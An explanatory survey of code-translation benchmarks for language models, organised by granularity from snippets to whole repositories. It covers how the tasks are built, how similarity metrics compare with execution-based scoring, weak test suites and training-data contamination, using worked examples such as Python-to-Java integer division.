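# Code-translation benchmarks by granularity: what snippet, function, file and repository tasks test in language models

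## What code translation is and what granularity means

Code translation is rewriting a program in another programming language while keeping its behaviour the same. Organisations need it when they want to stop using an old language. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia, for example, moved its platform from COBOL to Java (Chen, Xue and colleagues, 2025, *A Systematic Literature Review on Neural Code Translation*). Many projects now move C code to Rust, whose compiler rules out whole classes of memory errors. Programmers at first wrote the conversion rules by hand, which was slow and required an expert for each pair of languages. Since about 2020, researchers have trained neural networks to translate code, and they increasingly use large language models, which are trained on huge amounts of text and code to predict what comes next. Researchers compare these models using code-translation benchmarks,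 which are fixed sets of translation tasks with a fixed method of scoring the answers.

Here is a Python function that halves a whole number and rounds down, followed by a correct Java version.

```python
def half(n):
    return n // 2
```

```java
static int half(int n) {
    return Math.floorDiv(n, 2);
}
```

Most of the differences are superficial. Java requires types for the input and the result, and uses braces and semicolons. But a translator can get the division wrong. In Java, `n / 2` compiles and gives the same answer as the Python for every positive number, but for -7 it gives -3 because Java rounds towards zero, while Python rounds down to -4. Even the correct version matches the Python only for numbers that fit in a Java `int`, which has a maximum of 2,147,483,647, whereas Python integers can grow without bound.

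*A Comprehensive Survey on Benchmarks and Solutions in Software Engineering* (Guo, Huang and colleagues, 2025) represents the task as a mapping, Γ : S × T × C → P_T. S is the source code, T is the target language, and C is the context, meaning the libraries, programming interfaces and platform requirements that constrain the translation. P_T is the translated program, which must be functionally equivalent to the source. For `half`, C is almost empty because the function depends on nothing outside the language itself. In a working project, most functions call other functions, so C can be large.

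Code translation is closely related to code generation, which starts from a description in ordinary language, and to refactoring, which tidies a program's structure without changing its behaviour. Code generation is the hardest of the three to mark fairly, because the description may not fully specify the correct behaviour. For example, "Write a function that halves a whole number" leaves open what should happen to -7. In translation, anyone can run the original program to find out. Li, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) make the same argument for whole software projects in *RepoMod-Bench*, where the original project serves as an "unambiguous functional specification". They also run every test on the original program and use only those that pass to mark translations, which removes tests with wrong expected answers.

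The source program determines only how the translation should behave, leaving open how fast or readable the new code should be and how its parts should fit together. For example, *RustRepoTrans* (Ou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) shows a Python function, `mess_ratio`, that takes a debugging switch as an input. The Rust version looks up a program-wide setting instead, and both designs are reasonable. A program that behaves correctly may also not be a translation at all, since an agent can keep the behaviour intact by skipping the migration. *SWE Refactor Bench* (2026) calls this loophole "Blindness". Tests also only sample behaviour, so a suite for `half` with no negative odd number in it would pass the incorrect `n / 2`. *CodeTransBenchmark* (2026) lists among the limits on its own results that passing even a good test suite cannot certify that two programs are equivalent.

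### Four levels, and other ways to count them

Granularity is the amount of code that one task covers. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *RepoTransBench*, distinguish four levels.

- Snippet level: a stretch of code between two consecutive comments in a program, typically two or three lines. CoST and XLCoST contain tasks of this kind, along with whole functions.
- Function level: a single function such as `half`. The tasks often come from hand-written problem sets or from websites for coding practice. TransCoder-test, HumanEval-X and EvalPlus belong here.
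- File level: a complete program in one file, usually an entry to a programming contest or a worked solution from a website. CodeNet, AVATAR, xCodeEval, CodeScope and CodeTransOcean belong here.
- Repository level: an entire project, with all the files that its developers keep together. Besides the code that does the work there is test code, and there may be resource files, which the program reads as it runs, and configuration files. A Java project built with the tool Maven, for instance, needs a correct `pom.xml`, the file that lists the libraries it depends on.

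Other researchers define the levels differently. The review by Chen and colleagues lists statement, function or method, class or module, file or project, and snippet. The four levels above don't include the class, which groups several functions with the data they share. The review also combines files and projects, which Wang and colleagues separate, so "file/project level" can mean a twenty-line contest answer or a complete application. *CodeTransBenchmark* treats functions and snippets as one level. The benchmark G-TransEval also has four levels (token, syntax, library and algorithm), but these sort tasks by the kind of difficulty, and all of them fit inside a function.

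The same benchmark can therefore carry different labels. Ou and colleagues call both HumanEval-X and XLCoST "program level", while Wang and colleagues classify HumanEval-X as function level and split XLCoST into snippets and functions. Wang and colleagues classify AVATAR as file level, but Chen and colleagues describe its contents as function-level examples. A contest solution is often one file containing one function, so more than one label fits.

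### The unit, the context and the checking boundary

Some of the confusion arises because "granularity" combines three choices that a benchmark's designers make separately. The translation unit is the code that the model has to write. The supplied context is whatever the model sees, or receives ready-made, without having to translate it. The checking boundary is the level at which the tests check the result, which may be a function's return value, a library's classes, or a finished program's command-line output. In a task built on `half`, all three stay at the level of one function. The model writes that function and receives nothing else, and the test calls it and checks the number it returns.

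In RustRepoTrans, the model translates a single function, but it receives context from part of a repository, and the tests come from the Rust project's own suite. Ou and colleagues built the benchmark's 375 tasks from real projects that exist both in Rust and in C, Java or Python. One task concerns `OAEP_ENCODE`, a C function that pads a message before encryption. The model receives the C code and the signature of the Rust function, which gives its name, inputs and result type. It also receives the parts of the Rust project that the new function will need: a hashing function, a data type for the random-number generator, a constant and an import line. Ou and colleagues chose tests that cover the translated function. The paper therefore accurately uses "repository-level context" in its title and lists the task level as "function" in its comparison table.

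RustRepoTrans tasks average 5.4 dependencies each, while the other six benchmarks in the same comparison have none. The tasks are still short, averaging 150 tokens (words or fragments of words, the units in which language models process text) against 107 for TransCoder-test. The dependencies appear to matter a good deal. DeepSeek-R1, the strongest of the seven models that Ou and colleagues tried, translated 51.5% of the RustRepoTrans tasks correctly at the first attempt. It managed 73.7% on a sample from CodeTransOcean, whose programs are about three times as long on average. The comparison is imperfect because CodeTransOcean draws on a public website of solved tasks, and a model may have met some of them in training. Even so, the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that difficulty simply grows with the amount of code to translate.

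Benchmarks with the same unit can differ just as much in the other two respects. In RepoTransBench, the model translates a whole Python project into Java and can see the Java tests. Those tests call particular classes and functions, so they fix part of the design. CRUST-Bench, a set of C projects to be translated into Rust, supplies Rust interfaces as well as tests, according to *CodeMeepo* (2026), a paper on a system for migrating repositories. Li and colleagues give a coding agent (a language model that can also read files, edit them and run commands) the source project, an empty directory and the commands for building and running the result. They hide the tests and run them only through the command line or a web interface, so the agent can organise the new code as it likes.

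A pass means something different in each of these three repository-level benchmarks. When the interfaces are supplied and the tests are visible, a pass is weak evidence that a model could have worked out the target design alone. A pass at the command line is better evidence, but it does not show whether other programmers could use the translated parts as a library. The choice of boundary also limits which projects a benchmark can include. Li and colleagues had to leave out programs with graphical interfaces and libraries that need language-specific bindings, because the same test suite could not run on both the original and the translation.

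### Scoring, and the size of a task

A similarity metric, such as BLEU or CodeBLEU, scores how closely the text of a translation matches a reference translation. If the reference is `Math.floorDiv(n, 2)`, the wrong translation `n / 2` shares more symbols with it than `n >> 1` does, although `n >> 1` correctly halves `n` and rounds down in Java.

Execution-based metrics, such as computational accuracy and pass@k, score a translation by building it and running it against tests. A translation that uses `n >> 1` passes, while one that uses `n / 2` fails if at least one test uses a negative odd number.

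The figures below are from the first version of RepoTransBench. Wang and colleagues counted only tasks with Python as the source language, removed comments, and averaged over the tasks in each benchmark.

| Benchmark | Origin of the tasks | Level | Metric type | Tokens | Lines | Functions | Imports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLCoST (snippets) | GeeksforGeeks | Snippet | Similarity | 24 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
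| CoST (snippets) | GeeksforGeeks | Snippet | Similarity | 33 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| G-TransEval | HumanEval and others | Within a function | Similarity | 90 | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| HumanEval-X | HumanEval | Function | Execution | 65 | 8 | 1 | 0 |
| EvalPlus | HumanEval | Function | Execution | 65 | 8 | 1 | 0 |
| TransCoder-test | GeeksforGeeks | Function | Execution | 127 | 12 | 1 | 0 |
| CoST (functions) | GeeksforGeeks | Function | Similarity | 173 | 15 | 1 | 0 |
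| XLCoST (functions) | GeeksforGeeks | Function | Similarity | 196 | 19 | 1 | 0 |
| CodeNet | AIZU, AtCoder | File | Execution | 99 | 12 | 1 | 0 |
| AVATAR | AtCoder and others | File | Execution | 175 | 18 | 1 | 1 |
| xCodeEval | Codeforces | File | Execution | 209 | 22 | 1 | 1 |
| CodeTransOcean | Rosetta Code, d2l-ai | File | Similarity | 253 | 24 | 2 | 1 |
| CodeScope | Codeforces | File | Execution | 259 | 28 | 1 | 1 |
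| RepoTransBench | The Stack | Repository | Execution | 3,431 | 352 | 34 | 12 |

GeeksforGeeks is a website with programming exercises, and AIZU, AtCoder and Codeforces host programming contests. HumanEval is a set of 164 short, hand-written Python problems. Rosetta Code shows the same tasks solved in many languages. d2l-ai contains the code from a deep-learning textbook, and The Stack is a large public collection of source code.

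Function-level and file-level tasks are nearly the same size. The average CodeNet file, at 99 tokens, is shorter than the average function in TransCoder-test, and a typical task at either level contains one function and at most one import. Length therefore doesn't explain why a model might score better on functions than on files. A repository-level task, by contrast, has 34 functions and about 13 times as many tokens as a task in the longest of the earlier benchmarks.

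The exact numbers are somewhat uncertain. Ou and colleagues, who count over several source languages, report 98 tokens for HumanEval-X and 448 for CodeTransOcean, well above the figures in the table. They also list unit tests for both G-TransEval and CodeTransOcean, which Wang and colleagues classify under similarity-based evaluation.

Benchmarks use "repository" for projects of very different sizes. The average project in RepoTransBench has 352 lines, while those in RepoMod-Bench range from a 14-line web service with six tests to a 211,000-line calculator program. The smallest is shorter than the average XLCoST function, and the largest is about 600 times as long as the RepoTransBench average.

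Most of the evidence about language models and code comes from the small end of this range. *Position* (Cao, Chan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 672 benchmarks from 2014 to 2025, covering all kinds of programming tasks, and found that 66.9% work at the function level, 21.5% at the project level and 3.4% at the class level. Translation research also concentrates on functions. Of the 57 studies that Chen and colleagues reviewed, 42 translate functions, 10 snippets, 8 files or projects, and 6 classes, with some studies in more than one group. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the fact that a function is short and makes sense alone, while a project can exceed the amount of text a model can take in at once and its parts are hard to test separately.

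Cao and colleagues count 35 new project-level benchmarks among 210 new code benchmarks of all kinds in 2024, and 95 (97 elsewhere in the paper) among 316 in 2025. The share devoted to whole projects therefore rose from about 17% to about 30%. The review by Chen and colleagues covers only papers published before March 2025, so it misses most of that change.

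## Snippet level: a few lines scored by resemblance

The two main snippet-level benchmarks, CoST and XLCoST, both come from GeeksforGeeks, which publishes solutions to the same problem in up to seven languages. Contributors follow a template, so the solutions usually share their structure, variable names and comments. A comment such as "Compute sum of digits" therefore marks the same step in every language. Zhu, Suresh and Reddy (2022), in *Multilingual Code Snippets Training for Program Translation*, built CoST by cutting each program at its comments and pairing the pieces that follow matching comments.

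CoST covers 1,625 problems in C++, Java, Python, C#, JavaScript, PHP and C, and contains 132,046 pairs of snippets. *XLCoST* (Zhu, Jain and colleagues, 2022), a larger successor in the same seven languages, covers 11,265 problems and divides their solutions into 509,091 snippets, which form about a million pairs. Seven languages allow 42 directions of translation, but the coverage is uneven. CoST has 13,929 snippet pairs between C++ and Java and only 700 between C and PHP.

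The template sometimes fails, so for XLCoST, software compared the comments in each pair of programs. Two of the researchers then checked by hand any pair whose comments differed in number or were less than 80% similar on average. They discarded programs whose comment counts differed by three or more.

Even so, snippets with matching comments can contain different code. One XLCoST problem asks whether a number is divisible by 3. The C++ solution takes the number as text and adds up its characters in a `for` loop, while the Python solution takes an integer and strips off one digit at a time in a `while` loop. A faithful translation of the C++ snippet would look very different from the Python reference. The reference also works only in Python 2, where dividing two integers rounds down. In Python 3, it computes a digit sum of about 10 for 1332 instead of 9.

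The same program shows why these benchmarks don't run the translations. Its C++ version is split into the header lines, the opening line of a function, the digit sum, a `return` line with the function's closing brace, and the main program. The header compiles but does nothing, and the other four snippets don't compile alone because they need names or braces from their neighbours. A tester could paste a translated snippet back into a complete program, but the snippet would have to use that program's variable names, and XLCoST has no unit tests to run afterwards. *Execution-based Code Generation using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that some of the complete programs don't compile.

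Snippet pairs are also used as training data, and the evidence for their value is better there. Zhu and colleagues trained several models on CoST snippets before training them on whole programs. For CodeBERT, an early neural model of code, this raised the similarity score on Java-to-Python programs from 38.7 to 55.5. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found a gain on execution tests too, in *Automated Snippet-Alignment Data Augmentation for Code Translation*. They had a language model insert comments into XLCoST programs and rewrite the counterparts to match, which deals with mismatches like the one above. Four small code models trained on whole programs and then on snippets had pass rates 2.8 to 3.8 percentage points higher than the same models trained on programs alone. Nearly all of the gain was in translation into Java and C++, which require explicit types.

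Other researchers use the pairs to study how models align languages internally. *ZC3* (2023), for example, trains a model on XLCoST snippets to represent equivalent code in different languages similarly, so that it can find duplicated code across languages.

### BLEU and CodeBLEU

BLEU comes from research on translating human languages. It splits the candidate translation and the reference into tokens, then asks what share of the candidate's runs of one, two, three and four tokens also occur in the reference. A run counts at most as often as it occurs there. If those shares are p₁ to p₄, then

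BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

BP is a penalty for short answers. It equals 1 if the candidate's length c is greater than the reference's length r, and e^(1 − r/c) otherwise. Papers usually multiply the result by 100.

Suppose the task is to translate into Java a few lines of Python that sum the first `n` numbers in a list `a`. Here are a reference translation and two candidates.

```java
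// Reference
int total = 0;
for (int i = 0; i < n; i++)
    total += a[i];
return total;

// Candidate A: wrong
int total = 0;
for (int i = 0; i <= n; i++)
    total += a[i];
return total;

// Candidate B: correct
int sum = 0;
int i = 0;
while (i < n) {
    sum += a[i];
    i++;
}
return sum;
```

Candidate A reads one element too many, and it crashes if `a` has exactly `n` elements. But it differs from the reference in only one of 29 tokens, so its BLEU score is 90.6. Candidate B always gives the right answer and scores 39.7. If Candidate B also used `k` instead of `i`, no run of four tokens would match the reference and its BLEU score would be zero.

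Ren, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *CodeBLEU*, set out to fix this kind of problem with a metric that takes account of the structure of code:

CodeBLEU = α × BLEU + β × BLEU_weight + γ × Match_ast + δ × Match_df

BLEU_weight compares single tokens and gives keywords such as `int` and `for` five times the weight of other tokens. Match_ast parses both pieces of code into syntax trees, removes the leaves (which hold the names), and computes the share of the reference's subtrees that also occur in the candidate. Match_df does the same for data flow, the links that show which variable each value comes from. Each of the four components normally has a weight of 0.25.

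| | Candidate A (wrong) | Candidate B (correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Matching single tokens | 28 of 29 | 25 of 31 |
| Matching runs of two | 26 of 28 | 15 of 30 |
| Matching runs of three | 24 of 27 | 10 of 29 |
| Matching runs of four | 22 of 26 | 5 of 28 |
| BLEU | 90.6 | 39.7 |
| BLEU_weight | 97.8 | 78.7 |
| Match_ast | 100 | below 100 |
| Match_df | 100 | at most 100 |
| CodeBLEU | 97.1 | below 79.6 |

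CodeBLEU gives the wrong answer an even higher score than BLEU does. The operator `<=` is a leaf of the syntax tree, so Match_ast doesn't compare it, and the data-flow match is unaffected because values still flow between the same variables. Ren and colleagues recommend raising the weights of these two matches to 0.4 each, which would raise candidate A's score to 98.8.

CodeBLEU catches some errors that BLEU misses. Ren and colleagues give the example of a function that should end with `return y` but ends with `return x`. It scores 95.47 on BLEU and its syntax tree matches perfectly, but its data flow differs. They also asked ten programmers to rate translations from Java to C#. CodeBLEU's correlation with the ratings was 0.970, compared with 0.940 for BLEU. These correlations are based on the average scores of only four systems, so they suggest that CodeBLEU can rank systems but don't show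 that its score for a particular translation indicates whether the code works. One of the four systems was a group of human experts, who scored 84.75, barely above the best model's 82.74.

Similar languages cause a further problem, because a model can score well by copying its input unchanged. On XLCoST snippets, submitting the C++ source as C gets a CodeBLEU score of 84.2. Of the three trained models that Zhu and colleagues tested in that direction, only CodeT5 scored higher, with 90.45. CodeBERT scored 45.46. On CoST, copying C++ as C gets a BLEU score of 87.73, slightly above the 87.55 of the model the CoST researchers designed for the task.

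Later work on longer code confirms that right and wrong answers get overlapping scores. *Beyond BLEU* (2026) describes a test in which a model turns assembly code into a higher-level form and a compiler turns the result back into assembly. Programs that scored above 0.9 on similarity to the original often failed a behaviour check, while programs that scored below 0.7 often passed. *CONCUR* (2026), a benchmark for writing concurrent programs, also found substantial overlap in CodeBLEU scores.

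Researchers still report these metrics. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Code Translation* (2025) ranks models by BLEU and CodeBLEU. *Enhancing LLM-Based Code Translation with Verified Multi-Semantic Representations* (2026) relies mainly on tests, with CodeBLEU as a supplement, a choice that is easier to defend.

### G-TransEval: sorting by kind of difficulty

Jiao, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Evaluation of Neural Code Translation*, defined G-TransEval's four levels by the knowledge that a translation requires:

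- Token level: replacing one word or symbol with another, such as C++'s `INT_MIN` with Java's `Integer.MIN_VALUE`.
- Syntax level: changing a construction, such as a C++ loop over the characters of a string, which becomes a Java loop over positions.
- Library level: finding the equivalent library call. The top item of a stack is `top()` in C++ and `peek()` in Java.
- Algorithm level: solving the problem in a different way. In their example, a C++ function computes a factorial with a loop and the Java version calls itself.

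The benchmark has 125 tasks at each of the first three levels and 25 at the fourth, in Python, C++, Java, C# and JavaScript. Each task is a whole function with unit tests, unlike the pieces in CoST. Here are the percentages of Java-to-C++ translations that passed.

| Model | Token | Syntax | Library | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeT5 | 90.4 | 72.8 | 48.0 | 0.0 |
| StarCoderBase | 96.0 | 93.6 | 78.4 | 48.0 |
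| GPT-3.5-turbo | 99.2 | 87.2 | 81.6 | 68.0 |

CodeT5 is a small model that Jiao and colleagues fine-tuned on XLCoST, and the other two are large language models of the time. The larger models had closed much of the gap at the syntax and library levels by 2023, and all three are now long out of date. The amount of training data also mattered more at the harder levels. When Jiao and colleagues cut CodeT5's training set from 8,389 examples to 100, its token-level results hardly changed, but its pass rate fell by 70% at the syntax level and by 91% at the library level.

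The algorithm level is the least convincing of the four. It has 25 tasks, so each one is worth four percentage points. The label can also depend on which reference someone wrote. For example, a model could translate the factorial loop into an ordinary Java loop and pass. Other tasks are harder to pass this way because the source uses a feature with no counterpart in the target language.

G-TransEval has both references and tests, so it can also be used to check BLEU directly against test results. On token-level translation from Java to Python, the older model TransCoder-ST scored 90.1 on BLEU and passed 80.8% of the tasks, while GPT-3.5-turbo scored 55.3 and passed 96.0%. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Code Translation Technique* (2026), which tested newer systems on G-TransEval and a second set of functions, found a similar mismatch. Two older systems came close to a GPT-3.5-based system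 in similarity but did poorly on correctness.

### What a few lines can test

A snippet that includes all the relevant context can test whether a model knows the local conventions of the target language, such as how to declare a variable, write a loop or append to a list. These skills correspond roughly to the first three levels of G-TransEval.

A snippet often lacks the information needed to translate it correctly. For example, the C++ line `mean = s / n;` drops the fraction if `s` and `n` are both integers and keeps it otherwise. The right Python therefore depends on declarations that may be in another snippet. A model given only this line has to guess the types, so a low score might reflect a wrong guess rather than an inability to write Python.

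Snippet tests also cannot check control flow across a program, such as whether every path through a function returns a value. When Zhu and colleagues compiled whole programs translated by their models, the most common errors included unmatched brackets, bad indentation and files that ended too soon. A model can make these mistakes even when it translates most individual lines well. Because snippet scoring doesn't run the code, a score is never direct evidence of how the code behaves.

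The best argument for keeping snippet-level tasks is that they are easy to score and show where a mistake is. CodeBLEU needs a parser and a list of keywords, but no compiler, libraries or tests. Ren and colleagues objected to execution-based scoring because it needs a separate set-up for each language. If a model keeps writing `top()` where Java needs `peek()`, a three-line comparison shows the error, while a failed test on a long program may show only that something is wrong.

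Snippet tests matter most for languages that have few parallel examples or little working test tooling. Chen and colleagues consider snippets particularly useful where parallel code is scarce, and give PHP as an example. For an old in-house language whose compiler hardly anyone can still run, a few hundred snippets that an expert has aligned by hand may be the only practical test.

The published evidence doesn't cover this use, though. The scarce languages in CoST and XLCoST are C and PHP, which are scarce only on GeeksforGeeks and have excellent compilers and interpreters. Similarity metrics also need some tooling of their own. Zhu and colleagues had to extend CodeBLEU before it could score C and C++. Anyone who uses snippets this way should also report the score for copying the source unchanged, since it can exceed 80 between similar languages.

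## Function level: isolated functions run against unit tests

A function is usually the smallest piece of code that a tester can run by itself. The tester can call the translated function with chosen inputs and check the results. In *Unsupervised Translation of Programming Languages*, Lachaux, Roziere and colleagues (2020) presented TransCoder, a neural network that learned to translate between C++, Java and Python from unpaired code on GitHub. They wrote that a translator would ideally handle whole projects, but they worked with functions because these were short enough to train on and easy to check with unit tests, which are small programs that call a piece of code and examine what it does.

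### Where the functions come from

Lachaux and colleagues trained TransCoder without matched pairs of programs but needed them for its test set. They extracted functions from GeeksforGeeks problems that had solutions in C++, Java and Python. Published counts of the test set range from 852 to 948 functions, and only about half have working tests: 466 in C++, 481 in Java and 463 in Python.

Software read the input types from the Java solution and generated ten random test inputs per function. A script runs the model's translation and the published target-language solution on these inputs and compares the results. A faithful translation therefore fails if the published solution behaves differently from the source function. In *Exploring and Unleashing the Power of Large Language Models*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024) manually checked the 568 functions that had tests in at least one language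 and fixed 252 errors, including mismatched logic, code that crashed and faulty tests.

The Java–C# set in *CodeXGLUE* (2021), a collection of programming tasks for evaluating models, has 11,800 pairs of functions, 1,000 of them for testing. They come from four open-source Java projects (Lucene, POI, JGit and Antlr) that developers had ported to C#. The researchers paired functions with the same signature in similarly named classes and folders. They then dropped pairs that had too few tokens in common, which probably removed many functions that the C# developers had substantially rewritten.

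These functions rarely make sense alone. One example in the paper sets up a `PersianCharFilterFactory` by passing its inputs to a parent class and raising an error if any are left over. It can't run without the parent class, which isn't part of the task. Researchers therefore score this set by similarity, so the function-level set closest to real software gives no direct evidence about how the translated code behaves. Researchers don't always use tests when they are available. *Does Prompt Formatting Have Any Impact on LLM Performance?* (2024) reports BLEU scores for this set and for HumanEval-X, which does have tests.

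*CodeGeeX* (2023) introduced HumanEval-X, which extends HumanEval's 164 Python problems to C++, Java, JavaScript and Go. People rewrote each solution and its tests by hand, giving 820 solutions across the five languages and 20 translation directions. The model receives the source function and the target function's declaration (its name and types), but not the plain-language problem description, which would let it solve the problem from scratch instead of translating.

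The tests in HumanEval-X follow each language's conventions. Python's `bin(5)` returns `0b101`, while Java's `Integer.toBinaryString(5)` returns `101`, so the Java tests expect no prefix. Python rounds 2.5 to 2, while many other languages round it to 3, and the tests also allow for this difference. This makes the reference solutions look natural, but a Java translation that preserved the Python output could fail.

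Tao, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Unraveling the Potential of Large Language Models in Code Translation*, took a stricter approach with PolyHumanEval. The benchmark has hand-written solutions to the same 164 problems in 14 languages, for a total of 2,296 solutions and 182 translation directions. For each problem, the researchers wrote one language-neutral description of the input types, test inputs and expected results. Software turned this description into a test program for each language, so the tests are the same in all 14 languages.

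### Computational accuracy and pass@k

Lachaux and colleagues introduced computational accuracy, the share of functions whose translation gives the right result on every test:

CA = (1/N) × (ca₁ + ca₂ + … + ca_N)

N is the number of functions. Each ca is 1 if the translation gives the same output as the reference on every test input and 0 otherwise, so a translation that passes nine of ten tests scores 0. When TransCoder translated C++ into Java, only 3.1% of its translations matched the reference text exactly, but 60.9% passed all their tests.

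A model can also produce several different answers to the same task. The metric pass@k estimates the chance that at least one of k answers is correct. The tester collects n answers for each problem, counts the c correct ones, and computes

pass@k = average over problems of [1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)]

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n, and C(n − c, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers that are all wrong.

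Suppose a model translates a function five times and two of the translations are correct. Then pass@1 is 1 − 3/5 = 0.4. Of the ten possible pairs of translations, three contain no correct one, so pass@2 is 1 − 3/10 = 0.7. If the benchmark has one other function and the model never translates it correctly, the overall scores are the averages, 20% for pass@1 and 35% for pass@2. With one translation per function, pass@1 equals computational accuracy.

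The reported score can depend heavily on k, the number of candidate translations allowed per function. *The test set for the TransCoder system* (Davis, 2020) quotes a Facebook blog post saying that TransCoder correctly translates 68.7% of functions from Java to Python. That figure counts a function as correct if any of 25 candidates passes the tests. With a single candidate, the score was 35.0%. The higher score is relevant to programmers who can use tests to pick out the right candidate. Without tests, they would need another way to choose among the 25.

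### Integer division and the strength of a test suite

Functions are well suited to testing whether a model correctly translates code when similar syntax has different meanings in the two languages. For example, translating `half` literally into Java as `n / 2` gives wrong results only for negative odd numbers.

| n | Python `n // 2` | Java `n / 2` | Java `Math.floorDiv(n, 2)` |
|---|---|---|---|
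| 8 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 7 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| -7 | -4 | -3 | -4 |
| -8 | -4 | -4 | -4 |

The literal translation therefore passes every test that uses only positive numbers. Remainders also differ, since `-7 % 2` is 1 in Python and -1 in Java. A Python function that checks for odd numbers with `n % 2 == 1` would classify -7 as even if copied literally into Java.

People also miss this difference in rounding. Lachaux and colleagues present `(a + b) // 2` as the correct Python translation of the C++ function `(a + b) / 2`. C++, like Java, rounds integer division towards zero, while Python's `//` rounds down, so when the sum is -7 the original gives -3 and the translation gives -4. For ordinary 32-bit integers, `int((a + b) / 2)` would be right.

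The chance of catching the mistake in `half` depends on the range of the test inputs. Suppose a suite has ten inputs drawn at random from the whole numbers between -100 and 100. Only negative odd numbers expose the mistake, and they make up 50 of the 201 possible inputs, so the chance that the suite misses it is (151/201)^10, or about 6%. If the inputs are drawn from 0 to 100, the suite always misses it.

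For functions that take lists of integers, Lachaux and colleagues alternated between three ranges: 0 to 100, -100 to 100, and only 0 and 1. If `half` were tested on ten inputs chosen this way, with three from the -100 to 100 range, the mistake would go undetected about 42% of the time. A list contains several numbers, so it is more likely to expose the mistake.

A single test with n = 4 misses the mistake in `half` but still achieves full code coverage, because the function has only one statement. Researchers often cite coverage, the share of the code that the tests run, as evidence that a suite is thorough.

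Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, developed EvalPlus to strengthen weak test suites. They applied it to HumanEval, where the task is to write Python from a description. EvalPlus gives ChatGPT the reference solution and prompts it to generate about 30 difficult inputs per problem. It then makes many small changes to these inputs, such as adding or subtracting 1 from a number or removing an item from a list. It runs the model's code and the reference solution on all the inputs and compares their outputs.

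The average number of tests per problem rose from 9.6 to 764.1, and GPT-4's score fell from 88.4% to 76.2%. The ranking of models also changed: ChatGPT scored higher than Phind-CodeLlama, an open model, on the original tests (73.2% vs. 71.3%), but lower on the new ones (63.4% vs. 67.1%).

Most of those extra tests were unnecessary. Liu and colleagues also made a reduced suite with about 16 tests per problem, partly by keeping inputs that had exposed wrong answers from other models. GPT-4 scored 78.0% on it, close to its score on the full suite. When they kept only enough tests to preserve coverage, about 11 per problem, GPT-4 scored 86.0%, so those tests missed most of the errors that the new tests had caught.

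EvalPlus also requires someone to decide which inputs are valid. Liu and colleagues wrote conditions for 83 of the 164 problems, and EvalPlus discards inputs that break them. If `half` had the condition that n is at least 0, EvalPlus would discard -7, and `n / 2` would be an acceptable translation.

These results are for code generation. The effect on translation scores could be smaller, because the source function specifies behavior that a description may leave open. But the source function doesn't show that `/` means something else in the target language, so translation still needs tests for such differences.

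Translation also changes what counts as a faulty reference. Liu and colleagues found defects in 18 of HumanEval's own solutions, including a date checker that rejects 31 December 1999 because of missing brackets. In code generation, this is an error in the reference solution, but a faithful translation should also reject that date. The translation would then fail if whoever wrote the target-language solution had fixed the bug.

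### How high the scores are now

Early scores varied widely with the direction of translation. With one answer per function, TransCoder scored 80.9% from Java to C++ and 24.7% from Python to Java. Java and C++ are very similar at this level. In one function that Davis compares, six consecutive lines are identical in the two languages. Python functions don't state their types, so a translator has to work them out to write the Java version.

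Models also scored higher translating into Python than out of it on the later benchmarks. In 2023, a CodeGeeX model fine-tuned for translation scored 75.0% on HumanEval-X from Java to Python, but 42.0% from Python to Java. On PolyHumanEval, CodeLlama-13B averaged 86.2% when translating into Python and 66.9% when translating out of it. Its weakest target language was Rust, at 58.9%.

The clearest record of progress is on Yang and colleagues' cleaned version of TransCoder's test set. The first four scores below are theirs, averaged over four translation directions. The last two come from *EffiReasonTrans* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which gives one overall figure for each model.

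| Model | Computational accuracy |
|---|---|
| TransCoder | 36.2% |
| LLaMA-33B | 47.6% |
| TransCoder-ST | 52.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 87.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 86% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92% |

TransCoder-ST is an improved TransCoder that used automatically generated tests to filter its training data. The two groups of scores suggest that most of the improvement had happened by 2023, but they may differ in prompts and translation directions, so they don't show that DeepSeek-V3 is worse than GPT-3.5. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering, made fewer mistakes than DeepSeek-V3 but took more than six times as long.

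Strong models have nearly saturated this test set. A score of 92% leaves roughly 40 failed functions in each direction, and some of those failures may come from test errors that the cleaning missed. Much stronger models have appeared since DeepSeek-R1 was released in January 2025. The set can still show whether a small or specialised model has basic competence, but a difference of a point or two between leading models means little.

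The PolyHumanEval scores above left more room for improvement, especially in Rust, Swift and Dart. But CodeLlama-13B is a small model from 2023, so its scores are weak evidence of how hard the benchmark is for current models.

Saturated benchmarks are still convenient for comparing conditions on the same model. For example, *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (September 2026) used HumanEval with the EvalPlus tests to study how a prompt's wording affects the generated code.

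### Contamination

High scores on these sets may partly reflect memorization. GeeksforGeeks publishes its solutions in several languages, and the projects behind the CodeXGLUE set are open source in both Java and C#. The HumanEval problems are also public, with solutions in at least 14 languages. Training data that includes large amounts of public code may therefore contain the source function, the target function and the tests.

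HumanEval-X withholds the problem description, but this offers little protection against memorisation. A model that has already seen the problem can recognise it from the function's name or code and reproduce a Java solution it remembers.

Some researchers train on this kind of data deliberately. Wang and colleagues built the training data for EffiReasonTrans from a public collection of GeeksforGeeks functions with tests in Python, Java and C++, and removed functions that overlapped with their test set. Developers who collect training data from the web may not know that it overlaps with a test set.

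GPT-3.5 translated 87.9% of the cleaned TransCoder functions correctly, but only 18.0% of its answers were identical to the reference, so it usually wasn't reproducing a memorised reference word for word. It could still have memorised how to solve the problem and written the solution differently, or memorised another published version. A better check would be to change the source function slightly, for example by making `half` round up, and see whether the translation changes to match. A model that relied on memorisation would tend to produce a translation of the original function instead.

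### What isolation leaves out, and why it helps

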